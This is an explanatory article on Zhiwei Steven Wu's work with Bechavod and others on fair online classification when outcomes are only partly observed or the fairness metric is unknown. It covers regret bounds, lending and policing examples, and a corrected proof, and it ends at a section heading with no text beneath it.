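# Zhiwei Steven Wu's work on fairness in online learning with partial feedback

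## Why is it hard to be fair when only some outcomes are seen?

Fairness in online learning concerns algorithms that make decisions about a stream of people, such as whom to lend to or release on bail, and revise their decision rule as results come in. Most research on fair machine learning assumes that the algorithm can learn from every outcome. In practice, the feedback is often partial. Some outcomes are never observed, and sometimes nobody can write down the standard of fairness that the algorithm has to meet.

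Zhiwei Steven Wu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has co-written two theoretical papers on this problem, both with Yahav Bechavod of the Hebrew University. The first, *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, revised 2020), appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, when Wu was at the University of Minnesota. It studies decisions whose outcomes the algorithm sees only for the people it accepts. In the second, *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020), the algorithm sees every outcome but isn't told the standard of fairness.

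### A lender that sees only its own borrowers

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. If it refuses, its records never show whether the refusal was a mistake. The lender then trains its next lending rule on those records.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give a small worst-case example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Every applicant would repay a loan. One feature, x, equals −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. The lender gives each applicant the score θx, where θ is between 0 and some maximum B, and accepts anyone whose score is zero or more. A higher score means a higher estimated chance of repayment.

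With any starting θ above zero, the lender accepts the 10% and rejects the 90%. All its borrowers repay, so retraining on them sets θ to B, which raises their scores as far as the model allows. This also lowers the scores of the other 90%. If B is 3, the retrained model puts their chance of repayment below 5%, although all of them would repay. A lender with everyone's outcomes would have chosen θ = 0 and accepted everybody. The example is contrived, since a model with one parameter cannot rate both kinds of applicant highly. Even so, the lender could not detect the error from its own records, because they show only loans that were repaid.

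Collecting more records of the same kind may not help. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid to make a profit. The bank first lends to applicants whose credit scores are above a fixed cut-off and records who repays. It then fits a model to 10,000 sampled scores and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70%. Starting cut-offs of 650 or higher led to essentially useless rules, however much data the bank collected, while more lenient cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules.

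Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that some learners can never reach the best decision rule. This happens when the first rule is stricter than the best one and no update accepts a kind of applicant that the previous rule rejected. Methods that change only in response to errors behave this way once they make no errors on accepted applicants. The result does not cover every method, because a model can extrapolate from accepted applicants to rejected ones, sometimes correctly. The paper's remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance and to weight the resulting data by the inverse of that chance, so that a borrower who had a one-in-ten chance of a loan counts as ten borrowers.

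Real lending data confirm that accepted applicants are a poor guide to the rest. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used records from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Among 39,579 accepted applicants, 39% fell at least three months behind on repayments. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused, and 66% of those fell that far behind. Judging all applicants by the accepted ones would therefore underestimate the risk. This is the reverse of the error in the toy example, and it is not evidence that Monedo was turning away good risks as a group. But about a third of the random sample avoided serious arrears, and a lender that treats everyone it rejects as a bad risk ignores this. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on that assumption, it performed worst of the ten methods they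 compared.

### Patrols and the crimes they find

Police forces that use software to plan patrols have a similar gap in their data, because officers discover crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send their one officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. The mix of balls represents the system's current estimate of where crime occurs.

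Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other. Patrols in proportion to crime would split roughly 48 to 52. In the urn model, the share of patrols going to the second area always tends to 100%. When the two rates are equal, the long-run split is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues show that correcting the data before they enter the system can remove it. Their model followed a simulation by Lum and Isaac, who applied the commercial system PredPol to drug crime in Oakland and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

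Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. They found feedback loops both in predictive systems and in ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses much simpler statistics to send officers to areas with high recorded crime. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate in the short run, but their bias grew faster. In some simulations the bias tended towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, unlike in the earlier studies. The loop seems to come from how police gather the data, and which group it harms depends on the city and the initial records.

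### Online classification and regret

Theorists model such problems as *online classification* over T rounds. In each round, people arrive and an algorithm, the learner, classifies them as positive or negative, receives some feedback and updates its rule. A positive classification represents a loan, a job or release on bail. Each person has a true label, such as whether they would repay a loan.

A *hypothesis* is a fixed yes-or-no classifier. A *policy* is a random mixture of hypotheses, so it gives each person a probability of acceptance. A mixture of two hypotheses may satisfy a fairness rule that no useful single hypothesis satisfies.

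The usual measure of success is *regret*, the learner's total error minus that of the best fixed policy in a stated comparison class. When people arrive at random from an unchanging population, this is

Regret = err(π₁) + err(π₂) + … + err(π_T) − T × err(π*),

where π₁, π₂ and so on are the policies the learner uses, err(π) is the probability that policy π misclassifies a person, and π* is the best policy in the class. Theorists look for regret that is *sublinear* in T, which means that the average per round tends to zero. Regret of √T, for example, comes to 100 extra errors over 10,000 rounds, or 1% per round, and to 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.1%. The choice of comparison class matters a good deal. Low regret against the best *fair* policy is compatible with many more errors than an unconstrained lender would make.

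Under *one-sided feedback*, the learner sees the true label only for people it classifies as positive. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced this model in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, and it is still also called "apple tasting" because a shopper finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. They counted false acceptances separately from false rejections, which is natural because the learner finds out only about its false acceptances.

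The model differs from the better-known bandit problem, in which a learner always observes the loss from the action it took. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, point out that accepting a person reveals more than a bandit learner would see, because the label shows the loss from either decision. Rejecting a person reveals nothing, so the learner incurs the loss from any error without observing it.

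Missing labels make learning harder even without a fairness requirement. Suppose some hypothesis in the class makes no mistakes. According to the survey of earlier results in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the number of mistakes that the best learner makes against a hostile sequence of people then stays constant, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T, depending on the class. Wu later returned to the subject in *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu), which adds applicants who alter their features to win acceptance.

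### Fairness between groups

Wu's 2019 paper defines fairness by comparing two groups, such as women and men. A group's *false positive rate* is the share of its truly negative members whom the policy classifies as positive. In lending, it is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. A policy is *γ-fair* if the two groups' false positive rates differ by at most γ. With γ = 0.05, if the rate for women is 20%, the rate for men must be between 15% and 25%.

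Bechavod and colleagues call this an "equal opportunity" constraint, after a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. They use the same name for equal false negative rates, where the false negative rate is the share of truly positive people whom the policy rejects. Other authors use the term only for equal true positive rates, which is equivalent to equal false negative rates.

These rates refer to everyone who applies, including the people the lender turns away, so the lender cannot tell from its own records whether it is being fair. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that equal opportunity always appears to be satisfied when a decision-maker measures it only on accepted people. A lender could reject nearly every creditworthy woman and still find no gap in its data. Every borrower who repaid had been accepted, so the acceptance rate among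 them is 100% for both women and men. The same is true of borrowers who defaulted.

Even with perfect information, the group criterion requires less than its name suggests. In an example from the 2019 paper, half of all applicants are women and half are men, and half of each group would repay. One rule accepts all women and no men, a second does the reverse, and a policy applies one of the two rules at random, with equal probability, to each applicant.

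| Policy | False positive rate, women | False positive rate, men | False negative rate, women | False negative rate, men | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all women, no men | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Accept all men, no women | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Even mixture of the two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accept everyone | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Each of the first two rules discriminates as much as a rule can. Mixing them evenly equalises both error rates exactly, but it amounts to tossing a coin for each applicant, regardless of who is likely to repay. Accepting everyone also passes the test, and the 2019 algorithm does this to gather its first labels.

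The criterion can even rule out a policy that serves both groups better than the coin toss does. Suppose a lender learns to judge applicants with error rates of 20% for women and 30% for men, among both would-be defaulters and reliable borrowers. Creditworthy applicants of both sexes now have a better chance of approval than under the coin toss, and overall error falls from 50% to 25%. But the false positive rates differ by ten percentage points, so at γ = 0.05 the better policy violates the criterion, which the coin toss satisfies. Because the constraint limits the gap between error rates but not their size, the 2019 paper pairs it with regret, which penalises a learner for using the coin toss when a more accurate γ-fair policy exists.

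### Fairness between individuals

Group error rates are averages, so they can hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. A lender that accepted only applicants born on odd-numbered days would have roughly equal error rates for women and men, but two applicants with identical finances, born a day apart, could get opposite decisions. Dwork and colleagues raised objections of this kind in 2012, and Bechavod and Roth conclude that guarantees about averages over many people "promise little to individuals".

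The alternative that Dwork and colleagues proposed is *individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people receive similar probabilities of acceptance. Formally, a function d(x, x′) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and a policy π must satisfy

|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

for every pair of people. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and the policy accepts one with probability 0.8, it must accept the other with probability of at least 0.7. The birthday rule fails at once, because it gives two people at distance zero probabilities of 1 and 0.

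Individual fairness does not guarantee accuracy either. Deciding by coin toss treats everyone alike, so it satisfies individual fairness for any d. The larger practical obstacle is that someone has to supply d, and it is hard to say how much two loan applicants differ when every relevant fact about them counts.

### Two kinds of missing information

Wu's two papers each remove a different piece of information from the learner.

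| | 2019 paper | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who arrives | One person per round, at random from a fixed but unknown population | A small group per round, possibly chosen to make the learner fail |
| True labels | Seen only for accepted people | Seen for everyone |
| Standard of fairness | A known formula: false positive rates within γ of each other | An unknown similarity measure d |
| Evidence about fairness | Labels of accepted people | An auditor's report of one unfairly treated pair, if any exists |

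In the 2019 paper, the learner is given a definition of fairness but doesn't see the labels of rejected people, which it needs to check whether a policy is fair. In the 2020 paper, it sees every person's outcome at the end of each round, whether or not they were accepted. However, it isn't given d, the measure of how similar two people are, and the auditor names a pair without reporting their similarity.

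In the 2020 model, the learner receives the features and labels of the whole group, as Bechavod and colleagues state in their protocol. Descriptions that give both papers one-sided labels are therefore wrong about the 2020 paper. Bechavod and Roth, who later extended that model, also describe it as working with "full information" and list the 2019 paper as the one with one-sided feedback.

This difference determines where each method applies. A lender could not use the 2020 algorithm as it stands, because the algorithm needs repayment records for people who never received a loan. It would suit a school that predicts which pupils will pass an exam that all of them then sit. A learner that lacks labels can get them by accepting people it would otherwise reject, though this means making some bad loans. But accepting more people does not reveal d, which the learner can discover only through complaints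 about its past decisions.

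## How much accuracy does equal opportunity cost at every round?

Over many rounds, the learner loses little accuracy if it is allowed to be slightly less fair than its benchmark. In the 2019 paper, Bechavod and colleagues proved that a learner with one-sided feedback can keep two groups' false positive rates close in every round and still have regret of about √T, a standard rate for bandit problems with no fairness rule. Holding the rates closer together leads to more errors, and in the worst case no algorithm can avoid these extra errors.

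### Fairness from the first round

In the 2019 model, people are drawn independently from one unknown population, and the learner sees each person's group and other features. The fairness rule applies to every policy the learner uses, starting in round 1, when the learner has no data. It applies across the whole population, including people who have not yet arrived. The probability that all T policies satisfy the rule must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure.

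In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer asked why fairness should hold in each round, when a learner could instead equalise the average over all rounds. One answer is that a lender could then accept only women in odd-numbered rounds and only men in even-numbered rounds. The average false positive rates for the two groups would be equal, but every applicant would face a completely discriminatory rule.

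The fairness gap exists because the learner must be fair at every round. Accepting everyone and rejecting everyone are certain to be fair. For almost any other policy, the learner must estimate the false positive rates, and n labels leave an error of roughly 1/√n. If the rates must be exactly equal (γ = 0), no amount of data can prove that a useful policy complies, so a cautious learner would use constant rules forever. If γ is positive, the learner could stay safely below the limit, but it would lose accuracy. The 2019 paper therefore allows a disparity of γ + β, where β is the fairness gap, and measures regret against the best γ-fair policy.

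A learner needs no gap if it can check the fairness rule without data. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) require individual fairness and give the learner the similarity measure. Their algorithms satisfy this requirement exactly in every round because it does not depend on who is in the population. This requirement slows learning when people have many features. With d ≥ 4 features, regret over T rounds grows like T^((d−2)/(d−1)), and under one version of the measure, no algorithm has a better rate. For ten features and a million rounds, that is about 215,000 before constants and logarithms, compared with 1,000 for √T.

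### The algorithm

The 2019 algorithm begins by accepting everyone for about √T rounds. Rejecting everyone would be equally fair but would produce no labels.

From these labels the learner can estimate every policy's disparity to within about T^(−1/4). It keeps the policies whose estimated disparity is at most γ plus a margin of that size. With high probability, the best γ-fair policy is among them, and all of them satisfy the looser limit on the true population.

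Next, the learner must search this set for accurate policies. Minimising classification errors can be computationally hard even for simple hypothesis classes with no fairness rule. The paper therefore assumes an *oracle*, a subroutine that receives a list of people, with a loss for accepting and a loss for rejecting each one, and returns the hypothesis with the lowest total loss. It builds a fair oracle from this one using a method from Agarwal and colleagues (2018). The method adds a penalty for disparity to the losses, calls the ordinary oracle, adjusts the penalty and repeats until neither the policy nor the penalty can improve much.

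The accuracy penalty can stay small because removing excess disparity adds little error. The lender from the previous section has false positive rates of 20% for women and 30% for men, a gap that exceeds the limit of γ = 0.05. If it decides a random 5% of cases by a rule that accepts all women and no men, the rates become 24% and 28.5%, which is within the limit, and its overall error rises only from 25% to 26.25%. In general, removing an excess disparity of 0.05 this way adds at most 0.05 to the error rate. This method works because the paper assumes that the hypothesis class contains the two rules that accept everyone in one group and no one in the other.

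Bechavod and colleagues show that an optimal fair policy needs to mix at most two hypotheses. Each hypothesis can be plotted as a point by its loss and its disparity, and mixtures of hypotheses fill the polygon that these points span. The fairness rule confines the learner to the strip of this polygon where disparity lies between −γ and γ. A lowest-loss point in the strip always lies on an edge of the polygon, so it is a mixture of the two hypotheses at the ends of that edge. Considering only such mixtures keeps the set of policies small enough for the learner to estimate all their losses reliably from limited data.

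The last ingredient is a contextual bandit algorithm, which chooses actions for people with different features. Such an algorithm needs to know its loss after every decision, including rejections, so the paper changes the losses:

| Decision and true label | Original loss | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, would repay | 0 | 0 |
| Accept, would default | 1 | 2 |
| Reject, would repay | 1 | 1 |
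| Reject, would default | 0 | 1 |

Every rejection now has a loss of 1, so the learner can compute that loss without seeing the label. The change adds 1 to the loss for each person who would default, whether accepted or rejected, and nothing for anyone else. Every policy's total loss therefore rises by the same amount, so regret, which depends on the differences between policies, doesn't change.

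For the remaining rounds, the paper adapts a bandit algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2014. In each round the learner draws a policy at random from the fair set. It favours policies with low estimated regret, but varies its decisions enough to estimate the losses of other policies too, with the most precision for those that look best so far. Like the remedy of Kilbertus and colleagues, it weights each observed loss by the inverse of the probability of the decision. It also makes a shrinking share of its decisions by coin toss. None of this breaks the fairness rule, because a mixture of fair policies is fair. The main change to the 2014 algorithm allows for a fair oracle that finds the best policy only approximately.

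### The price of a smaller gap

Theorem 3.1 of the 2019 paper gives the guarantee. Let |H| be the number of hypotheses and let δ be at most 1/√T. The fairness gap is then at most of order

β = √ln(|H|/δ) / T^(1/4),

and the expected regret is at most of order √T × ln(|H|/δ), up to further logarithmic factors. Besides the two one-group rules, the hypothesis class must contain the two constant rules. The truly negative members of each group must also make up a share of the population that does not shrink as T grows.

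A longer first phase gives a smaller gap. If the learner accepts everyone for T^(2θ) rounds, its regret is about T^(2θ) and its gap is about T^(−θ), for any θ from 1/4 to 1/2. Setting θ below 1/4 does not reduce regret, because the bandit phase adds about √T regardless.

A much simpler method, *explore, then exploit*, accepts everyone for n rounds and then uses the policy that looks best in those data for the remaining rounds. The labels give each policy's accuracy to within about 1/√n, so the chosen policy can make about T/√n extra errors over the remaining rounds. The table compares the two methods for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

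| θ | Rounds accepting everyone | Fairness gap | Regret, 2019 algorithm | Regret, explore then exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2/5 | 63,000 | 0.004 | 63,000 | 63,000 |

Bechavod and colleagues call the simple method's regret at θ = 1/3 sub-optimal. It is worse than √T, but their lower bound rules out a better rate when the gap is 0.01. The more complicated algorithm improves on the simple one only when θ is below 1/3, which requires allowing a wider gap.

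Whether that is a good exchange depends on how firm the fairness limit is. With γ = 0.05, a gap of 0.03 allows disparities of up to 0.08. A lender with a hard limit of 0.05 would have to set γ to 0.02, and its regret of 1,000 would then be measured against the best 0.02-fair policy. By the repair argument, that policy makes at most 0.03 more errors per round than the best 0.05-fair one, or up to 30,000 more overall. With a gap of 0.01, the same lender would set γ to 0.04. Its regret would be about 10,000, and the stricter benchmark would add at most 10,000 errors. For a hard limit, the simple method's worst-case guarantee is therefore at least as good.

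### Why no algorithm can avoid the trade-off

The lower bound uses two populations that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the learner must keep its disparity within 0.01 and is compared with the best policy that has no disparity. The learner has two good classifiers, A and B, and the two constant rules.

| Rule | Error, population 1 | Disparity, population 1 | Error, population 2 | Disparity, population 2 |
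|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0 |
| B | 0.23 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Accept everyone, or reject everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

In population 1 the learner should always use B, and in population 2 it should always use A. But A has four times the permitted disparity in population 1, so the learner may give it at most a quarter of the weight there. The same limit applies to B in population 2. Until the learner knows which population it faces, it has to respect both limits, so at least half the weight must go to constant rules. A constant rule makes 0.27 more errors per person than the best fair classifier, so the learner averages over 0.13 more errors per round than that classifier.

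The populations differ in only a quarter of cases, where a 54–46 split in one becomes 46–54 in the other. In general, the number of rounds needed to distinguish such populations grows like 1/γ², where γ is the disparity the learner is allowed. Regret must therefore grow at least as fast as 1/γ². Setting γ to T^(−θ) makes this rate T^(2θ), which matches the algorithm's.

This result concerns growth rates and does not predict the number of errors. At γ = 0.01, 1/γ² is 10,000, but with its constants included, the proof guarantees confusion for only about 0.03 of a round. The example is also a worst case, and a learner may identify a fair policy much sooner in a population with clearer differences.

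### Obstacles to using the algorithm

The paper contains no experiments, and the NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. One called it "a work in progress" and complained that it had neither experiments nor a conclusion. Another argued for acceptance and did not consider the lack of experiments a "show-stopping flaw", but found the analysis hard to follow. The published version by Bechavod and colleagues still ends with the statement of the lower bound, and the proof is in the longer version.

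Experiments would be useful because the constants in the proofs are so large that the bounds are not very informative in realistic cases. Lemma 3.10 bounds the difference between a policy's true regret per round and twice its estimated regret by 1000 × ln(|H|²T²/δ)/√t in round t. With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, this bound is still about 48 in the final round, although regret per round cannot exceed 1. The bound would fall below 1 only after roughly five billion rounds. The proof also requires so much random exploration that, with these numbers, the learner would still decide about 40% of applications by coin toss in the millionth round. A practitioner would choose smaller values, but the proof would then no longer apply.

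The assumption that applicants are drawn independently from a fixed population matters at least as much. The learner sets its fairness constraint using only the labels from the first phase and never revises it, so policies that were fair at the start could become unfair if the mix of applicants changed after a recession. As Bechavod and colleagues note, Blum and colleagues showed in 2018 that when an adversary instead chooses who arrives, equal false positive rates can be impossible even on average over time. This holds even when the learner sees every label and each hypothesis is fair by itself.

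In the model, the learner also sees each accepted person's label before the next person arrives, whereas a loan may take years to repay. The learner must know each person's group and be free to use it in decisions, so a lender that does not record applicants' sex or race could not run the algorithm.

The most direct criticism is about the first phase. If half of all applicants would default, accepting everyone for 1,000 rounds means about 500 bad loans. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, argue that a bank would be unlikely to tolerate such concentrated losses. They propose exploring a little in every period while capping the share of accepted people who turn out to be bad risks. Suppose the cap is 15% and a lender's current rule accepts 1,000 people, of whom at most 100 will default. The lender can then accept about 58 more people from parts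 of the population it knows little about, because the total stays under the cap even if all 58 default.

Keswani and colleagues tested this on census data from about 251,000 Californians, treating an income above $50,000 as repayment. With fairness measures, the approach averaged 74,100 in revenue per period, compared with 75,700 for an unattainable classifier trained on unbiased data with all outcomes and 44,900 for the method by Kilbertus and colleagues. The approach needs an existing rule that already meets the cap, and it does not guarantee that false positive rates stay close in every round. The experiments left out the 2019 algorithm, so they do not show how large its losses would be.

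### Who bears the cost of exploration

Regret adds up everyone's errors, so it does not show which group suffers them. At first, the 2019 algorithm accepts everyone, so it treats both groups alike. Later it limits only the disparity in false positives, so creditworthy members of one group could still receive most of the wrongful rejections.

While at Microsoft Research, Wu had already studied whether a minority can be worse off because an algorithm also learns from a majority. In an example from *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018), a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges with unknown travel times. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority drivers, 5% can use either bridge and the rest can reach only the bottom one.

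The service uses LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm that favours options with little data. When both groups use the service, it quickly gathers data on the top bridge, so it sends drivers who have a choice over the bottom one to learn about that too. If the top bridge is faster, the minority's regret grows like √T, whereas it would stay bounded with only minority drivers. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps the minority by just as much. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, because the difference between the bridges is too small to detect in time. The example sets that difference at 1/√T, so over a million rounds the minority drivers with a choice, about 2,500 of them, could lose only about 2.5 units of reward in total.

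The same paper found that the problem nearly disappears when small random differences in every option's features make the data varied enough. A *greedy* algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best, then does almost as well as any other, both overall and for the minority, so no user has to accept a worse option for the sake of later users. A later version, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020), added a proof that every algorithm can still have regret of order √T when the random differences are the same for all options.

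These results do not carry over directly to lending, because they assume that every choice produces an observed result, and a lender observes no result after rejecting an applicant. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a more general test that extends to arbitrary feedback. It shows that the greedy algorithm's regret is sublinear exactly when a condition called partial identifiability holds. Greedy learning therefore works only on easy problems, where almost any reasonable algorithm also succeeds.

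Baek and Farias (2021) proved in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that, where exploration is necessary, policies with the lowest total regret divide the burden least fairly between groups, because they place it on the most disadvantaged groups whenever they can. A fair division adds little to total regret, which the paper illustrates with doses of the blood thinner warfarin for patients of different races and ages. Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead minimise the regret of whichever group does worst. Sharing results cuts each group's worst-case regret by about half when four groups have the same options, but doesn't help when they have no options in common.

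## Can a learner treat similar people alike without knowing who is similar?

A learner can do this in the long run if someone can recognise and report unfair treatment. In the 2020 paper, Bechavod, Jung and Wu proved that a learner's regret and the number of rounds in which it treats a pair unfairly can both be sublinear in T, without the learner ever receiving the similarity measure d. Their original proof contained an error, and the corrected bounds are so much weaker that they guarantee little in the first million rounds.

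### An auditor in place of a formula

For most decisions, nobody can write d down. Joseph and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by using the outcome itself as the measure, so in lending, all creditworthy applicants count as alike. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) objected that this ties fairness to the prediction. A college may want to make up for past discrimination, for example, even if some of the students it admits get lower grades.

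Their alternative was a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot put a number on it. In each round, their learner chooses among k people. The regulator then lists every pair whose chances of selection differed by more than their distance. The learner doesn't know d, but it does know its form, a Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, x′) = ‖Ax − Ax′‖.

This is the straight-line distance between two people's features after multiplication by a fixed matrix A, so the learner has to discover only the entries of A. Gillen and colleagues proved that regret grows like √T and that violations larger than ε occur in at most about k²n² ln(n/ε) rounds, where n is the number of features. With two people per round, ten features and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,800 rounds, ignoring constant factors, however long the learner runs.

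The 2020 paper drops the assumption about the form of d, which can be any function that is symmetric and never negative. d need not satisfy the triangle inequality, so Ana may resemble Ben and Ben may resemble Carl without Ana resembling Carl. It can also change from round to round. The auditor has an easier task too, because it names only one unfairly treated pair per round, however many there are. But the 2018 learner has less information in one respect, because it sees a result only for the person it chose.

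The auditor reports a pair when

|π(x) − π(x′)| > d(x, x′) + α,

where α is the auditor's tolerance. Suppose a school predicts which pupils will pass an exam, and its policy gives Ana a positive prediction with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.3. Their distance is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.1. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the permitted 0.2, so the auditor can report the pair and indicate that Ana had the higher probability.

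The school knows its own probabilities, but it doesn't learn how much of the difference was acceptable. If it raises Ben to 0.5, the difference is still 0.3, and the auditor can complain again. Complaints about this pair stop only when the difference is 0.2 or less.

### Turning a complaint into training data

An ordinary online learner reduces only classification errors, so the 2020 algorithm converts each fairness complaint into such errors. When the auditor names Ana and Ben, the algorithm adds C copies of Ana with the label 0 and C copies of Ben with the label 1 to that round's data. These made-up labels don't depend on who passed the exam.

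A policy's expected error is π(Ana) on each copy of Ana and 1 − π(Ben) on each copy of Ben. Its total error on the copies is therefore C × (1 + π(Ana) − π(Ben)), which grows with the difference in treatment. With C = 10:

| Probability for Ana | Probability for Ben | Error on the added copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10 |

The error would keep falling if Ben overtook Ana. The copies don't prevent this overcorrection, but the auditor could later report it as a violation in the other direction.

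If the auditor reports nothing, the algorithm adds C copies of an arbitrary person with label 0 and C copies of the same person with label 1. Every policy makes exactly C errors on these copies, so they keep the amount of data per round constant without favouring any policy.

The algorithm then passes the enlarged data to any standard online learner. The simplest choice is *exponential weights*, which starts with equal weights on all hypotheses and lowers each weight according to the hypothesis's errors. The weights serve as the probabilities in the next round's policy. The procedure does not use d or α.

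Regret on the enlarged data combines accuracy and fairness, and C sets their relative weight. For exponential weights, this combined regret is at most 2(k + 2C)√(T ln|H|), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. It remains to show that low combined regret implies both low ordinary regret and few violations. The original proof was correct for ordinary regret, but the error was in the part about violations.

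### The error and its correction

In the NeurIPS 2020 version, Bechavod and colleagues chose a constant C large enough that every round with a violation adds at least 1 to the combined regret, even if the learner classifies everyone correctly. Since the combined regret is of order √T, they concluded that the number of rounds with a violation is also of order √T.

This leaves out the rounds without a violation, in which the learner can be more accurate than its benchmark. The benchmark is a single policy that must be fair to the pupils in all T rounds, whereas the learner avoids a complaint if its current policy is fair to the pupils in the current round. The learner can therefore use a more accurate policy that would be unfair to other pupils.

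Suppose the learner commits a violation in 200 of 1,000 rounds, and each violation adds 1 to the combined regret. In the other 800 rounds, it makes an average of 0.25 fewer errors per round than the benchmark. The gains and losses cancel, so the combined regret is zero even though a fifth of the rounds contained a violation.

Bechavod and colleagues acknowledged the error in a January 2022 revision. They defined R as the learner's errors minus the benchmark's, counting only rounds without a violation, and proved that the number of violations is at most the combined regret minus R. In the example, R is −200, which accounts for the 200 violations. The revision then assumed R ≥ 0, which excluded cases like this one and restored the √T bounds.

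They argued that R should rarely be very negative. If some fair policy is highly accurate, the learner has little room to beat it. If the people in each round resemble those in other rounds, a policy that is fair in one round will probably be fair in the others. Both arguments are plausible, but neither covers a hostile sequence of people, which the original theorem was meant to cover. A school could not check the assumption, because the benchmark depends on the unknown d.

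In April 2022, a further revision by Bechavod and colleagues removed the assumption and accepted slower rates.

| Version | Regret | Rounds with a violation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | √T | √T | Proof of the violation bound is wrong |
| January 2022 | √T | √T | Valid if R ≥ 0 |
| April 2022 | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | Valid without that assumption |

The new proof allows for the largest accuracy advantage the learner could have. With k people per round, that is k errors per round, or kT in total. Each violation adds more than Cα to the combined regret, measured against a policy that keeps every pair's difference within d. Such a policy always exists, because giving everyone the same probability qualifies. It follows that

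Cα × (rounds with a violation) ≤ 2(k + 2C)√(T ln|H|) + kT.

Dividing by Cα makes the last term kT/(Cα). If C is constant, this term grows in proportion to T, so the bound does not show that violations become rarer. If C grows with T, the term grows more slowly than T, but the regret bound, which is of order C√T, gets larger. Setting C to about T^(1/4) makes both bounds grow like T^(3/4).

The last revision also removes the fairness gap that the earlier versions' theorems shared with the 2019 paper. The benchmark now has the auditor's full tolerance.

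### How much the corrected bounds guarantee

The result to cite is Theorem 4.3 of the April 2022 revision, since the introduction to that revision still mentions a √T rate. If C is the larger of T^(1/4) and k, exponential weights guarantees

rounds with a violation ≤ (6/α)√(T ln|H|) + (k/α)T^(3/4),

regret ≤ 6√(ln|H|) × T^(3/4).

The table applies these formulas to a school with two pupils per round, 1,000 hypotheses and a tolerance of 0.1.

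| Rounds | Bound on rounds with a violation | As a share of rounds | Bound on extra errors per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 790,000 | 79% | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 117 million | 12% | 0.04 |
| 1 trillion | 20 billion | 2% | 0.008 |

Below about 460,000 rounds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. The √T formula in the earlier versions would have given a bound of about 163,000 violations in a million rounds, with the benchmark limited to half the tolerance.

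A larger C would reduce the violation bound but weaken the accuracy guarantee. In the million-round case, raising C from about 32 to 320 lowers the violation bound to about 168,000 but raises the regret bound to about 3.4 million, more than the two million predictions the school makes.

These bounds are worst-case. They hold even if an adversary sees each policy before choosing the pupils, their labels and the pair to report, and even if d changes every round. A school with an ordinary intake might receive far fewer complaints. The theorem limits regret as well as violations, which matters because a school could avoid complaints altogether by deciding every case by coin toss.

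However, the usefulness of low regret depends on the auditor's judgement. If the auditor considers all pupils alike, the comparison class contains only policies that give every pupil nearly the same probability. The learner could then match the best fair policy and still predict badly.

### A faster algorithm with a weaker adversary

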